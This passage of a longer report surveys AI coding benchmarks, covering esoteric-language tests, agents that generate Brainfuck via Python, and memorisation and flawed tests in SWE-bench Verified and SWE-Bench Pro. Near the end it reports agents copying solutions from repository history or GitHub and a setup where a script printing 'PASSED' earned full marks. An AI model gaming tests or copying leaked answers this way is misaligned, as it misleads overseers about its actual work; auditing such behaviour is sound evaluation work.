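Brainfuck has eight single-character commands, which move along a row of cells, change the number in a cell, repeat part of the program, and read or print a character. A Befunge-98 program is a grid containing arrows that steer the computer left, right, up or down. A Whitespace program contains only spaces, tabs and line breaks, so it looks blank. Unlambda builds everything, including numbers, by applying a few basic functions to one another. A Shakespeare program reads like the script of a play, and its characters set each other's values with flattery and insults. For example, "a cat" is worth 1, "a big cat" 2 and "a pig" −1.

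This Python program prints the letter A:

```python
print("A")
```

This Brainfuck program does the same:

```
++++++++[>++++++++<-]>+.
```

Computers store the letter A as the number 65. The first eight plus signs put 8 in the first cell. The commands in brackets then repeat until that cell reaches zero. Each time, they move one cell to the right, add 8 there, move back and subtract 1. After eight rounds the second cell holds 64. The last three commands move to it, add 1 and print the result.

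All five languages can in principle express any computation, so every problem has a solution in each. Sharma and Chopra wrote 20 problems at each of four difficulty levels. One easy problem is to add two integers, and one of the hardest is to find the longest rising sequence in a list. These are textbook exercises, so the problems and methods are common in training data even though the five languages are not. A solution counts only if it passes all six of a problem's tests. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript, and Kimi K2.5 and the largest Qwen 3 model missed one in each language.

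To estimate rarity, Sharma and Chopra counted the GitHub repositories labelled with each language's name. They found 684,596 for Python, 2,028 for Brainfuck, 125 for Whitespace, 86 for Befunge-98, 25 for Unlambda and 11 for Shakespeare. Python therefore has about 340 times as many labelled repositories as Brainfuck and more than 60,000 times as many as Shakespeare. These figures are rough because owners don't have to label their repositories, and "whitespace" may also label tools that tidy blank spaces in ordinary code. The agent study counted files instead and found about one Brainfuck file for every 100,000 Python files, one Whitespace or Befunge-98 file for every million, and one Shakespeare file for every ten million. The two estimates of Brainfuck's rarity differ by a factor of several hundred, but in both counts Brainfuck is the most common of the esoteric languages covered and Shakespeare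 is the rarest.

### Writing programs without tools

In the first study, the prompt contained the problem and a language guide of roughly 80 to 140 lines. Five models wrote their programs in one go, and none solved more than five of the 80 problems in any esoteric language.

Sharma and Chopra then added three worked examples to the prompt, which they report raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Their scores for each model and language show a smaller gain, from 26 solved problems to 31 out of 2,000. GPT-5.4 solved five more problems in Befunge-98, and the other gains and losses cancelled out. Examples can help more in a language that resembles a familiar one. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025) tested models on four other languages, including Pyth, which derives from Python. According to Sharma and Chopra, examples in that study raised the Pyth score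 from 16.7% to 30.8%.

Feedback helped a little more. After each failed attempt, the model received the input, expected output and actual output for all six tests, along with any error message, and could revise its program up to five times. GPT-5.4 solved nine problems in Befunge-98 this way (11.2%), the best result in any of the five languages. Its best result in Brainfuck was five problems. Adding a second model to criticise or plan the program did not improve the results further. All the problems solved by any model, with any method, were among the easiest 20.

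The models' failures differed by language. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most programs followed the grammar but did the wrong thing. In the other three languages, between 70% and 100% of programs failed before they started to run, as had most programs in Gleam and MoonBit. Sharma and Chopra suggest that models with very little exposure to a language lack its grammar, and that with somewhat more exposure they learn the grammar but still can't express an algorithm in it. The division may be less clear-cut, since most Shakespeare failures were programs that crashed while running, according to the project page for the first version of *EsoLang-Bench*.

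The score of exactly zero in Whitespace probably reflects, in part, how hard it is for a chat model to reply with only blank characters. The worked examples that Sharma and Chopra list for Whitespace have the same names as three problems in the benchmark, so the models may have failed even to copy a program from the prompt. Sharma and Chopra confirmed that models can reproduce a Whitespace program character by character when they continue a correct one. But when the models had to start from nothing, they added explanations and formatting marks, even when told to print only blank characters, and the interpreter (the program that runs the code) rejected anything visible. By the language's definition, an interpreter should ignore visible characters, though the spaces in an English sentence would still have corrupted the program.

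### The same problems with tools

The agent study kept the problems and changed almost everything else about how a model could work on them.

| | First study, March 2026 | Agent study, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Five | Four, without Unlambda, whose interpreter was slow |
| Guide to the language | In the prompt | In the prompt |
| Running programs | Up to five revisions after automatic feedback | Unlimited runs, on any input the agent chose |
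| What the scoring tests revealed | Input, expected output and actual output | Only how many tests passed |
| Submissions | The final program | Up to three |
| Files and other programming languages | None | The agent could edit files and run Python |
| Memory between problems | None | One long session, in which the agent's files remained |

The agents learned less from the scoring tests than the models in the first study did, but they could run their own experiments, write in a language they knew well, and reuse what they had built for earlier problems. Six agents attempted the problems in order and could not return to one after finishing it. The table shows the percentage of problems each agent solved.

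| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80 | 80 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70 | 80 | 15 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5 | 5 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5 | 11.3 |

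GPT-5.4 solved 319 of 320 problems. Since the first study used the same model at the same reasoning setting, extra training data cannot explain the improvement. Kimi K2.5 was also in both studies and gained almost nothing outside Whitespace, so tools alone don't explain the rise either. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra ran every session three times, and no agent's score in any language varied by more than two problems. Moving GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 to a different agent program lowered their scores by at most two problems per language.

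The same six agents differ by 88 percentage points here but by only 6.6 on SWE-bench Verified, which uses bugs from popular Python projects. An agent's skill at ordinary Python work therefore doesn't reliably predict what it can do in an unfamiliar language.

The first version of the benchmark also tested agents, with much worse results. Its project page reports that they did about twice as well as prompting alone, with a best score of 13.8% in Brainfuck for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which scored 98.8% in June. Codex can run different models, and its score depends heavily on which one it uses. In June it solved 5 Brainfuck problems with GPT-5.4 mini and 79 with the full GPT-5.4. In the abstract of the first version, Sharma and Chopra argued that high scores on ordinary benchmarks "increasingly reflect memorization rather than genuine reasoning". They removed that sentence when they revised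 the paper in May, and GPT-5.4's later results are evidence against it, because the model can hardly have memorised solutions to 80 problems in Shakespeare.

### Programs that write programs

The two strongest agents rarely wrote Brainfuck or Befunge-98 by hand. They wrote a Python program whose output was a program in the esoteric language, a technique called metaprogramming. The following Python program, for example, writes a Brainfuck program that prints "Hello":

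```python
def print_letter(letter):
    return "+" * ord(letter) + ".[-]"

print("".join(print_letter(x) for x in "Hello"))
```

For each letter, the function looks up its character code and writes that many plus signs. It then adds a full stop, which prints the letter, and `[-]`, which sets the cell back to zero. The result is 520 characters of Brainfuck that the author of the Python program doesn't have to write or read.

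The technique becomes valuable when a program needs arithmetic. Adding two integers is the fourth problem in the benchmark and takes a single line in Python. A Brainfuck program receives the number 57 as two character codes, 53 for "5" and 55 for "7". A cell holds only values from 0 to 255, so the program must keep each digit of a larger number in its own cell, carry from one to the next, and handle minus signs separately. A person writing this by hand has to remember which cell the program is at after every command, because one missing arrow puts every later step in the wrong place.

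Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand, in 102, 5 and 115 characters. Its handwritten program for adding two integers had 1,884 characters and failed. Opus then wrote a small Python library that tracked the current cell, gave cells names, and supplied functions for copying, comparing and clearing them. It used this library to generate a 24,500-character program that passed all six tests, and kept using the library for the rest of the session. In another recorded session, which allowed the agent to return to earlier problems, Opus built a program for the least common multiple of two numbers from its earlier work on the greatest common divisor.

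To test whether metaprogramming caused the high scores, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra told the two strongest agents to write the target language directly and removed the tools that could run a generator. In Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved problems to 27 and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. The ban also took away the command line, so part of the drop may come from losing other useful scripts. GPT-5.4 still solved 24 more problems than it had with feedback in the first study, so roughly a third of its rise from 5 to 79 came from the other changes, such as unlimited test runs and files that persisted between problems.

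The agents needed a language they were already good at, but it didn't matter much whether that language was Python. When they had to write their generators in JavaScript, Opus solved 63 problems and GPT-5.4 solved 77. In Rust, Opus solved 55 and GPT-5.4 solved 79.

The researchers also tried to pass the strategy on to three weaker agents. They first gave the agents short written advice, condensed from Opus's reasoning, to treat Python as a compiler, store numbers digit by digit, test many inputs, and correct the generator instead of its output. Then they added a small library of working Python code, taken mostly from Opus's sessions, with functions for arithmetic and for printing numbers but no finished solutions. The table shows how many of the 80 problems each agent solved.

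| Agent and language | No help | Written advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini evidently failed because they could not build a working generator, not because they lacked the idea. They could use one that worked. The Brainfuck library did give them some of the hardest parts of many problems, such as reading, adding and printing numbers. But Haiku 4.5 had the same library and still solved almost nothing.

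Extra testing had similarly uneven effects. When the limit on test runs per problem rose from three to unlimited, Opus improved in both languages, Sonnet improved only in Befunge-98, and Haiku improved in neither. All six agents could check every program easily and exactly with an interpreter, yet their average scores ranged from 11.3% to 99.7%, so checkability alone doesn't explain how well they performed. An easy check does little for an agent unless it can work out why a program failed and change its approach.

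Metaprogramming fits the transfer explanation better. An agent that writes a generator turns a task in a very rare language into one in a very common language. It still needs to know what the eight Brainfuck commands do, but the guide in the prompt covers that in a few lines. Most of the remaining work is ordinary programming, such as choosing names, writing functions and fixing bugs, which public code has plenty of.

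### Why Whitespace was easier than Brainfuck

All six agents did better in Whitespace than in Brainfuck, mostly by a wide margin, although Brainfuck has 16 times as many labelled repositories and about ten times as many files. Five of the six also did better in Shakespeare than in Brainfuck, although Shakespeare has only 11 labelled repositories. The rank correlation between repositories and the average score of the six agents, calculated as for the nine languages earlier, is −0.40. Four languages are too few to show that rarer languages are generally easier, but the order clearly isn't the one the frequency explanation predicts, in which scores rise with the amount of public code.

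The likely reason is what each language provides. Whitespace's instructions resemble those of an ordinary processor. They can read a whole number, add, multiply, divide and print a number, so adding two integers takes a handful of steps. A Brainfuck program must build these operations from adding and subtracting 1. Befunge-98 also has built-in arithmetic, but the position of every character affects the program's route through the grid, so a small edit can break code elsewhere. Shakespeare's sentences are long-winded but fairly regular, and the strongest agents could write them directly.

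Whitespace poses a special difficulty because ordinary editing tools can silently change blanks. Opus dealt with this before starting the first problem by writing an 84-line Python program that translated named instructions into the right spaces, tabs and line breaks. On the project page for the agent study, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra write that agents solve Whitespace without a generator and that banning generators barely affected Whitespace scores, which is hard to reconcile with Opus's translator. No model wrote a correct Whitespace program in the first study, but Whitespace became the easiest of the four languages once agents could save their programs to a file and run them.

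### Whether these languages are simply hard

Even a skilled Python programmer would find Brainfuck difficult on first seeing it, so the low scores in the first study might come from the design of the languages rather than their rarity. Sharma and Chopra give both causes when describing the benchmark and call the deliberately exotic syntax the more important one, but in an appendix they argue that rarity is the main cause.

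They reply that difficulty alone would not make scores in the esoteric languages drop straight to zero above the easiest problems, and they give four reasons. AI systems have reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They have also made new discoveries, such as a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 steps. Models do well in languages somewhat rarer than Python, such as Rust. And when researchers make a mathematical expression steadily more complicated, models' ability to analyse it declines gradually.

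The objection is about the languages, since the Python scores had already shown that these 80 problems are easy. The two achievements in mathematics therefore don't answer it, although they show that models can solve very hard problems. Rust doesn't settle it either, because its designers meant it for practical use and it has a great deal of public code. The sudden drop to zero has another possible cause. A program must pass all six tests, and many of the harder problems depend on reading and printing numbers correctly, so a model that can't do that in Brainfuck, for whatever reason, will fail all of those. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models also failed the harder problems that involve only text, such as removing the vowels from a string. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that a proper test would need an invented language, with its complexity held fixed and the amount of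 training data varied. Without that control, an invented language is both unfamiliar and awkward, like the unusual instruction set in the third version of Anthropic's hiring test for performance engineers.

Rare languages designed for practical work offer a partial test. *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation* (Li and Krishnamachari, 2026) studied Idris, whose type system is unusually strict. A type in Idris can state, for example, that a list has exactly three items, and the compiler rejects any program that might break that rule. GitHub has 2,275 Idris repositories, close to the number labelled as Brainfuck, though the two counts use different methods. Given one attempt at each of 56 exercises from Exercism, a public practice site, GPT-5 solved 22 (39%). On the exercises that the languages share, it solved 45 of 50 in Python and 35 of 47 in Erlang, which has about 33,000 repositories.

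GPT-5 solved 39% of the Idris exercises in one attempt, while the newer GPT-5.4 solved 2.5% of the 80 problems in Brainfuck. The comparison is loose because the models and problems differ, but it suggests that language design accounts for much of the gap between the two languages. Rarity still seems to matter, because scores rise from Idris to Erlang to Python, as does the number of repositories. Idris may also be harder than Erlang for other reasons, such as its strict compiler.

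Li and Krishnamachari then tried to help GPT-5 with the exercises it had failed. The figures are the total number solved out of 56.

| Help given | Exercises solved |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Results of failed tests from the website, once or five times | 27 |
| A manual of common errors, which GPT-5 wrote itself | 30 |
| The official Idris manual | 34 |
| Compiler messages and failed tests, up to 20 rounds | 54 |

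The first figure may be 23, since Li and Krishnamachari also count 33 exercises left over. The last method owes some of its advantage to allowing many more attempts than the others. But the number of attempts can't be the whole explanation, because a second to fifth round of feedback from the website added nothing. Most of the revisions under the last method fixed compiler errors, and once a program compiled, it usually needed few further changes. Idris's strictness makes it hard to write in one go, but it also gives an agent precise information about what to fix.

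Cangjie, a general-purpose language that Huawei released in June 2024, is new rather than esoteric. In *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) translated 155 HumanEval problems into Cangjie and gave them to three models. The agents had up to 15 steps to search the official documentation, run pieces of code and check complete programs against a set of public tests. A separate set of hidden tests determined the score.

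| Model | Written in one go | With up to five searches of the documentation | As an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.2% | 47.1% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 7.7% | 52.9% | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.2% | 65.8% | 81.9% |

Documentation helped these models far more than it had helped older ones in Gleam and MoonBit. The agents also did much better than a small model, which was trained specially on Cangjie and solved 34.8%. The Qwen3-Max agent's score fell by 20 points when Shen and colleagues removed its search function, and by the same amount when they instead removed its ability to run and check code. In a new language with a conventional design, an agent seems to need both a description of the language and a way to find out what it has misunderstood.

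## SWE-bench Verified and the memory of popular repositories

SWE-bench Verified asks agents to resolve 500 real issues, mostly bugs, in 12 popular Python projects. Its language, its repositories and often its exact problems are all common, whereas the esoteric-language tests posed common problems in rare languages. The original fixes have been public for years, so a high score could mean that a model is good at fixing bugs or that it remembers these particular fixes.

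### How the benchmark works

Each problem in the original SWE-bench, released in 2023, began as a GitHub issue, a message reporting a bug or requesting a feature. A programmer later resolved the issue and wrote tests for the fix. The agent receives the issue text and a copy of the repository from just before the fix, and edits the code without seeing the tests.

The agent's code must still pass the tests the old code passed, which shows whether the agent broke anything else. It must also pass the tests the old code failed. For example, an issue in the algebra library SymPy reported that a function crashed on (2*x)/(x-1), and the issue's test calls the function on that expression and checks the answer.

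Some tests were less fair. One issue in scikit-learn, a machine learning library, reported that a function ignored a setting called `copy`. The test required a warning with exact wording, which programmers had settled on in a later discussion that the agent could not see. To remove such problems, OpenAI had 93 programmers review 1,699 of the 2,294 problems (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Three people judged each problem, and a serious objection from any one excluded it. This removed 68% of the reviewed problems, and the 500 in SWE-bench Verified come from the rest.

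In 2024, the best system OpenAI tested with GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably seen them. By February 2026, the top score was 80.9%.

### Flawed tests and remembered fixes

That month OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. Flawed tests reject correct solutions and lower the score, while fixes that models have memorized raise it.

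OpenAI looked for flawed tests in the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, only one way of writing the fix could pass the tests. For example, the tests for a problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out, and 5.1% had other flaws. These percentages don't apply to all 500 problems in the benchmark, because OpenAI chose the ones that a strong model often failed. But the 82 flawed problems alone make up 16% of the benchmark.

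OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem to see whether they remembered the fixes. GPT-5 had the description, the original fix and the tests, and it could vary its prompts over 15 turns. Another model judged how much information each answer added to what the prompts had supplied. For the strongest cases, a further check confirmed that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

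One problem concerned Django's login code, which searched the database for a user even when the username was missing. GPT-5 supplied the problem's number and a phrase from the issue, which said that the code shouldn't query the database when the username is `None`. GPT-5.2 named the right file and function and produced these lines:

```python
if username is None or password is None:
    return
```

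They match the original fix exactly. The hint explains the username check but doesn't mention a password. For another Django problem, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix, including its line numbers, when given only the problem's number.

All three models could recite parts of some problems or fixes, but OpenAI did not publish how many. A model that can recite a fix on request may not use it while solving a problem. There is some evidence that GPT-5.2 did, because it solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue does not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter at about version 4.1. Memory can therefore be especially useful when a test is unfair, because it supplies the detail that the issue leaves out.

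### How many fixes models remember

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how widespread this memory is. Experts split the text of each issue into pieces and revealed them to a model one round at a time, from general to specific, without the repository. After each round, they compared the model's answer with the original fix and looked for details that the prompt had not contained. Every model tested showed clear signs of memory in more than 65% of the problems. In more than 18%, the model recalled actual lines of the fix or details of the tests.

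The 18% is more convincing than the 65%, which includes answers that only named an affected file or function. An experienced Django programmer could sometimes guess those from the issue. Finding a problem through a web search is even weaker evidence. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) ran 40 searches for 20 SWE-bench problems to see whether the problems and their solutions were easy to find, but treated each hit only as a lead for a person to check.

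Sometimes a model doesn't need to remember anything because the issue contains the answer. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 251 fixes that a GPT-4 agent wrote for SWE-bench. For 33% of them, the issue included the complete solution. Another 13% were wrong but passed the tests.

### Disguising a repository

If familiarity raises scores, making a familiar repository look unfamiliar should lower them. Chen and colleagues disguised the SWE-bench Verified repositories in four ways that don't change what the code does.

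1. A model rewrites the issue in different words and a second model checks that no requirement has disappeared.
2. A program renames the repository's own files, classes and functions. `QuerySet`, Django's name for a set of database results, might become `LedgerSuite`. The program also applies the new names to the issue, and translates the agent's commands back before running them on the real repository. Names that belong to Python or to other libraries stay the same.
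3. Another program shuffles the order of functions and classes within a file, and keeps any definition that needs another one after it.
4. A model rewrites the code around the bug so that it looks different but behaves the same, including the bug.

The researchers shuffled and rewrote only the files or code that the original fix had changed. They ran the tests on each altered repository and kept it only if the bug was still there and everything else still worked. They made three altered versions of each problem and averaged the scores over the three.

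| Model | Original | Only names changed | All four changes | Extra steps with all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% | 116% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not tested | 42.3% | 81% |

Disguising the problems with all the changes at once lowered scores by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which attempted only the 300 problems with the strongest signs of leakage, had the largest drop. Of the individual changes, renaming lowered scores the most, and rewording the issue had almost no effect.

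For GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, more than 80% of the extra steps went into finding and reading code. In one Django problem, the framework overwrote a programmer's own method whose name had the form `get_FOO_display`. In the original repository, the agent searched for that pattern in the folder where Django keeps such code and found the faulty lines almost immediately. The disguised version used `render`, `label` and unfamiliar folder names, so the agent first had to list the files and work out how the project was organised. It took 217 steps instead of 37 to submit the same fix.

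### Separating familiarity from difficulty

Another possible explanation for these drops is that the new names make the code harder to understand. Any reader can guess roughly what a class called `QuerySet` contains, but the name `LedgerSuite` is misleading even to someone who has never used Django.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 110 issues from the March 2026 edition of the SWE-rebench benchmark, all of which appeared after the release of GPT-5.4 mini. If confusing names make any repository harder, the disguise should lower the score on these issues too. If the disguise mainly keeps the model from using what it memorized, it should make little difference, because the fixes were written after the model's training ended. GPT-5.4 mini solved 19 of the 110 issues (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. The disguise increased its steps by only 8%, compared with 76% on SWE-bench Verified.

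This comparison measures the effect of the same disguise on old and new issues, so it is useful even though the two sets clearly differ in difficulty. But the evidence is thin. It covers one model, which solved about a quarter fewer problems on SWE-bench Verified with the disguise. The same proportional loss on the new issues would be only four or five bugs, which chance could hide.

The result also doesn't show whether the model remembered the particular bugs and fixes or knew Django in general. General knowledge of Django would help with new Django issues as well. Chen and colleagues report that the extra work on the new issues was greater in old and widely used repositories, which suggests that general knowledge of a repository matters too.

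### Problems from before and after the training cut-off

A simpler test of memory compares a model's scores on problems published before and after its training data ends. If scores fall sharply at that date, the model may have remembered the older problems. Programming contests suit this method because they publish new problems in a similar style on known dates. LiveCodeBench, for example, collects contest problems with their publication dates, so researchers can test a model only on those it can't have seen.

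The weakness of this method is that the newer problems may also be harder. GPT-5.4 mini scored 46.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 17.3% on the newer issues, a gap of 29.5 points. The disguise removed only 11.2 points from its score on the older set, so familiarity with names and layout probably explains well under half of the gap. Different projects, harder bugs and flawed tests could account for the rest. Contest problems are more uniform, but they also vary in difficulty. They reuse standard methods too, so a drop at the cut-off would show that a model remembered exact solutions but would be little evidence of how well it had learned the methods. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) cites recent security benchmarks on which the cut-off had only a limited effect on scores.

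Wu and colleagues also found that a new repository may contain old code. They came across this while building a method to detect contamination in models whose training data is secret. The method first tests whether a repository was in the training data. It selects code that recurs in the repository and includes a word that few other repositories use, shows the model everything up to that word, and checks whether the model can supply it. A model that has never seen the repository will sometimes guess correctly. If it does so with probability *p*, its chance of at least *k* correct answers in *n* attempts is

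sum from *i* = *k* to *n* of C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*),

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* attempts out of *n*. With a 10% chance of guessing, a model would get six or more right in 20 attempts only about 1% of the time. Six correct answers would therefore be good evidence that the repository was in the training data. The actual method also gives more weight to words that are rare and hard to guess.

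To check the test, Wu and colleagues used open models with known training data and added 200 repositories created after that data was collected. All 200 should have tested negative, but some tested positive, and 90.3% of those errors came from reused code. For instance, one new business application contained template code for Spring, a popular Java framework, that was already in the training data. A benchmark made from new repositories can therefore still contain code the models were trained on.

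### Scores without the familiar problems

The second stage of *BenchChecker* checks whether a fix was still in its repository at a model's training cutoff. It compares the fix with the code at that date, and runs the tests if the comparison is unclear. This shows which fixes were probably in the model's training data, but not which ones it memorized. The Stack v2 contains 78.9% of the 500 fixes in SWE-bench Verified.

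Wu and colleagues removed the probably contaminated problems and recalculated the published scores. The table shows the best system for each of five models. The last column is a correction for difficulty, explained below.

| Model and release | All 500 problems | After removal | Loss in points | Loss with the same mix of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 22.4% | 12.9% (17 of 132) | 9.5 | 7.4 |
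| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 47.2% | 33.3% (43 of 129) | 13.9 | 11.2 |
| Claude 4, May 2025 | 76.8% | 70.1% (122 of 174) | 6.7 | 2.9 |
| Doubao-Seed, May 2025 | 78.8% | 74.7% (130 of 174) | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 71.8% | 64.4% (96 of 149) | 7.4 | 4.1 |

Wu and colleagues report that the loss shrank from 42.5% of the original score in 2023 to 5.2% in 2025. These percentages make the change look larger than it was, because GPT-4's 42.5% loss was from a very low score. GPT-4 lost 9.5 points, and Doubao-Seed lost 4.1.

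The remaining problems are also harder, so part of the loss is unrelated to memory. Problems that take a programmer one to four hours make up 8% of the full benchmark but 14% of what remains for Doubao-Seed. The last column corrects for this by giving each level of difficulty its original weight. After this correction, the 2025 models lost 1 to 4 points, much less than GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which suggests that strong recent models rely less on having seen the fix.

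Having seen a fix doesn't guarantee success either. The ten best systems all failed 30 of the problems whose fixes were probably in their training data. In 16 of these, the agents looked for the bug in the wrong place. One Django bug needed a one-line change to a function that returns the name of a time zone, but the model edited a function in the database code.

### Different tasks in public repositories

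Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) looked for memorised solutions in another way in *SWE Atlas*. They wrote 284 new tasks for 18 public repositories, in which agents answer questions about the code, write tests or refactor code (reorganise it without changing its behaviour). They then compared successful solutions with the reference solutions using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of added lines found in both solutions divided by the number found in at least one. A copied solution would score close to 1.

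The average similarity was between 0.08 and 0.11 for writing tests, so there is little sign of copying. For refactoring, it was 0.35 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. Raghavendra and colleagues describe this as sharing a third to half of the added lines, but the overlap is larger. If two solutions are equally long, a similarity of 0.51 means they share about two-thirds of their lines.

The refactoring tasks come from changes that programmers made to these projects, so the models may have seen the originals. High similarity to the original doesn't prove that a model remembered it, because refactoring often moves existing lines to a new place, and 64% of the tasks specify the functions that the new code must provide, so independent solutions will look alike. A model can also remember the idea of a fix and write it differently, which a similarity check would miss. Raghavendra and colleagues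 acknowledge that their check can't rule out contamination.

Adkins and Trapaidze (2026), in *The Recall Trap*, gave models 12 code snippets from each SWE-bench Verified repository and found that several snippets from a few files worked better than one from each of 12 files. Memory is an unlikely explanation. If longer stretches of familiar code had prompted models to recall the fix, the advantage should have been larger in more popular repositories, but its correlation with the number of GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity, was only 0.12. This result doesn't measure how much memory raises scores overall, and because all 12 repositories are popular, it can't show how models would do in an obscure one.

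### SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks from 11 repositories in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. GPT-5 had questioned models about these tasks in the same way and found fewer and milder signs of memorization, and no model reproduced a complete fix. Models also scored much lower on SWE-Bench Pro at first, but the difference doesn't necessarily show how much leakage had inflated the older scores.

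The gap between scores on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro can't be attributed to memory alone, because the benchmarks differ in many other ways. The tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are longer, often involve several files and cover more languages. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The models could have become better at coding, or they could have seen more of the solutions.

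Many of the tasks were also broken. OpenAI's automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. A review by AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of all tasks). A separate review, with five engineers per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI put the share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

Strict tests lower scores by rejecting correct work, as in SWE-bench Verified, while lenient tests raise them by accepting incomplete work. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an article on the forum LessWrong, reports that lenient tests were the most common fault in a check of 100 random tasks. One task asked for a way to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address. OpenAI's engineers picked lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and its AI-assisted review did so in 4.1%.

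Agents could also find answers without remembering them. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) explains that the public version of the benchmark could contain later versions of each repository, which an agent could read with ordinary commands. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark after some models copied solutions in this way.

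The most thorough audit is *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, October 2026). AI agents checked the tasks, 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging the problems the agents flagged, and a final review covered the whole set. The researchers repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, so only 251 of the 731 needed no changes of their own. A repair to a task's instructions counted only if an engineer who had never seen the original wrote a solution from the new text alone that passed the hidden tests.

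One task in a security scanner called vuls required the program to report the name of an application stored as `Sample.app`. The hidden test expected `Sample`, but the instructions did not mention removing the `.app` ending, and every agent failed. After the engineers added that detail, all five systems they tried solved the task.

Dan and colleagues also blocked internet access, except for the connection to the model, and deleted the later history of each repository. In an earlier round of checks, one strong model had copied solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks. When the researchers blocked GitHub, it solved only 237 of those tasks. They also graded every fix in a fresh copy of the repository. In the original setup, a program that replaced Python with a script that printed "PASSED" earned full marks without changing the code, so an automatic test is reliable only if the agent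 can't tamper with it.

On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4%, and the weakest of the 11 systems solved 87.2%. Much of the earlier difficulty had evidently come from the tasks themselves. The new scores could still reflect memory, because the original fixes are older than the models and cutting off the internet doesn't remove what a model learned in training.

### Common bugs and common kinds of work

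A company that uses agents on private code should expect somewhat lower success than SWE-bench Verified scores suggest, and longer runs while the agent learns the codebase. In the disguised repositories, GPT-5.4 mini kept about three-quarters of its score and DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept more than nine-tenths, so most of what these models can do must come from skills that transfer between repositories.

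Contamination is much weaker evidence on whether AI learned to fix bugs early because bug fixing is a common kind of work. It shows the effect of seeing an exact problem or repository many times, which is a different sort of frequency. SWE-bench Verified can't settle the question, because its 500 problems are all the same kind of work, and agents with similar scores on it can differ enormously in unfamiliar languages. It also contains only issues that came with tests. Dan and colleagues note that some training environments for coding agents use the same format, so models can practise this work with automatic scoring. Bug fixing is both common and easy to check, and the benchmark can't show which of the two mattered more. The same difficulty would arise with a model that writes training code from published ideas, since it could do well without having seen the exact program.

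*SWE Atlas* suggests what happens when tests are a poorer check. Models would pass between 60% and 80% of its refactoring tasks if tests alone decided the result. Raghavendra and colleagues also used an expert-written checklist, which covers such things as whether the agent deleted old code that its changes had made unnecessary. The best agent met both standards on 48.6% of the tasks. The lower score may mean that models have learned to satisfy tests rather than finish the job, or only that the checklist sets a higher standard. In either case, a programmer who relied on the tests would often accept a refactoring that still needed work.

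## The programming work developers hand to AI

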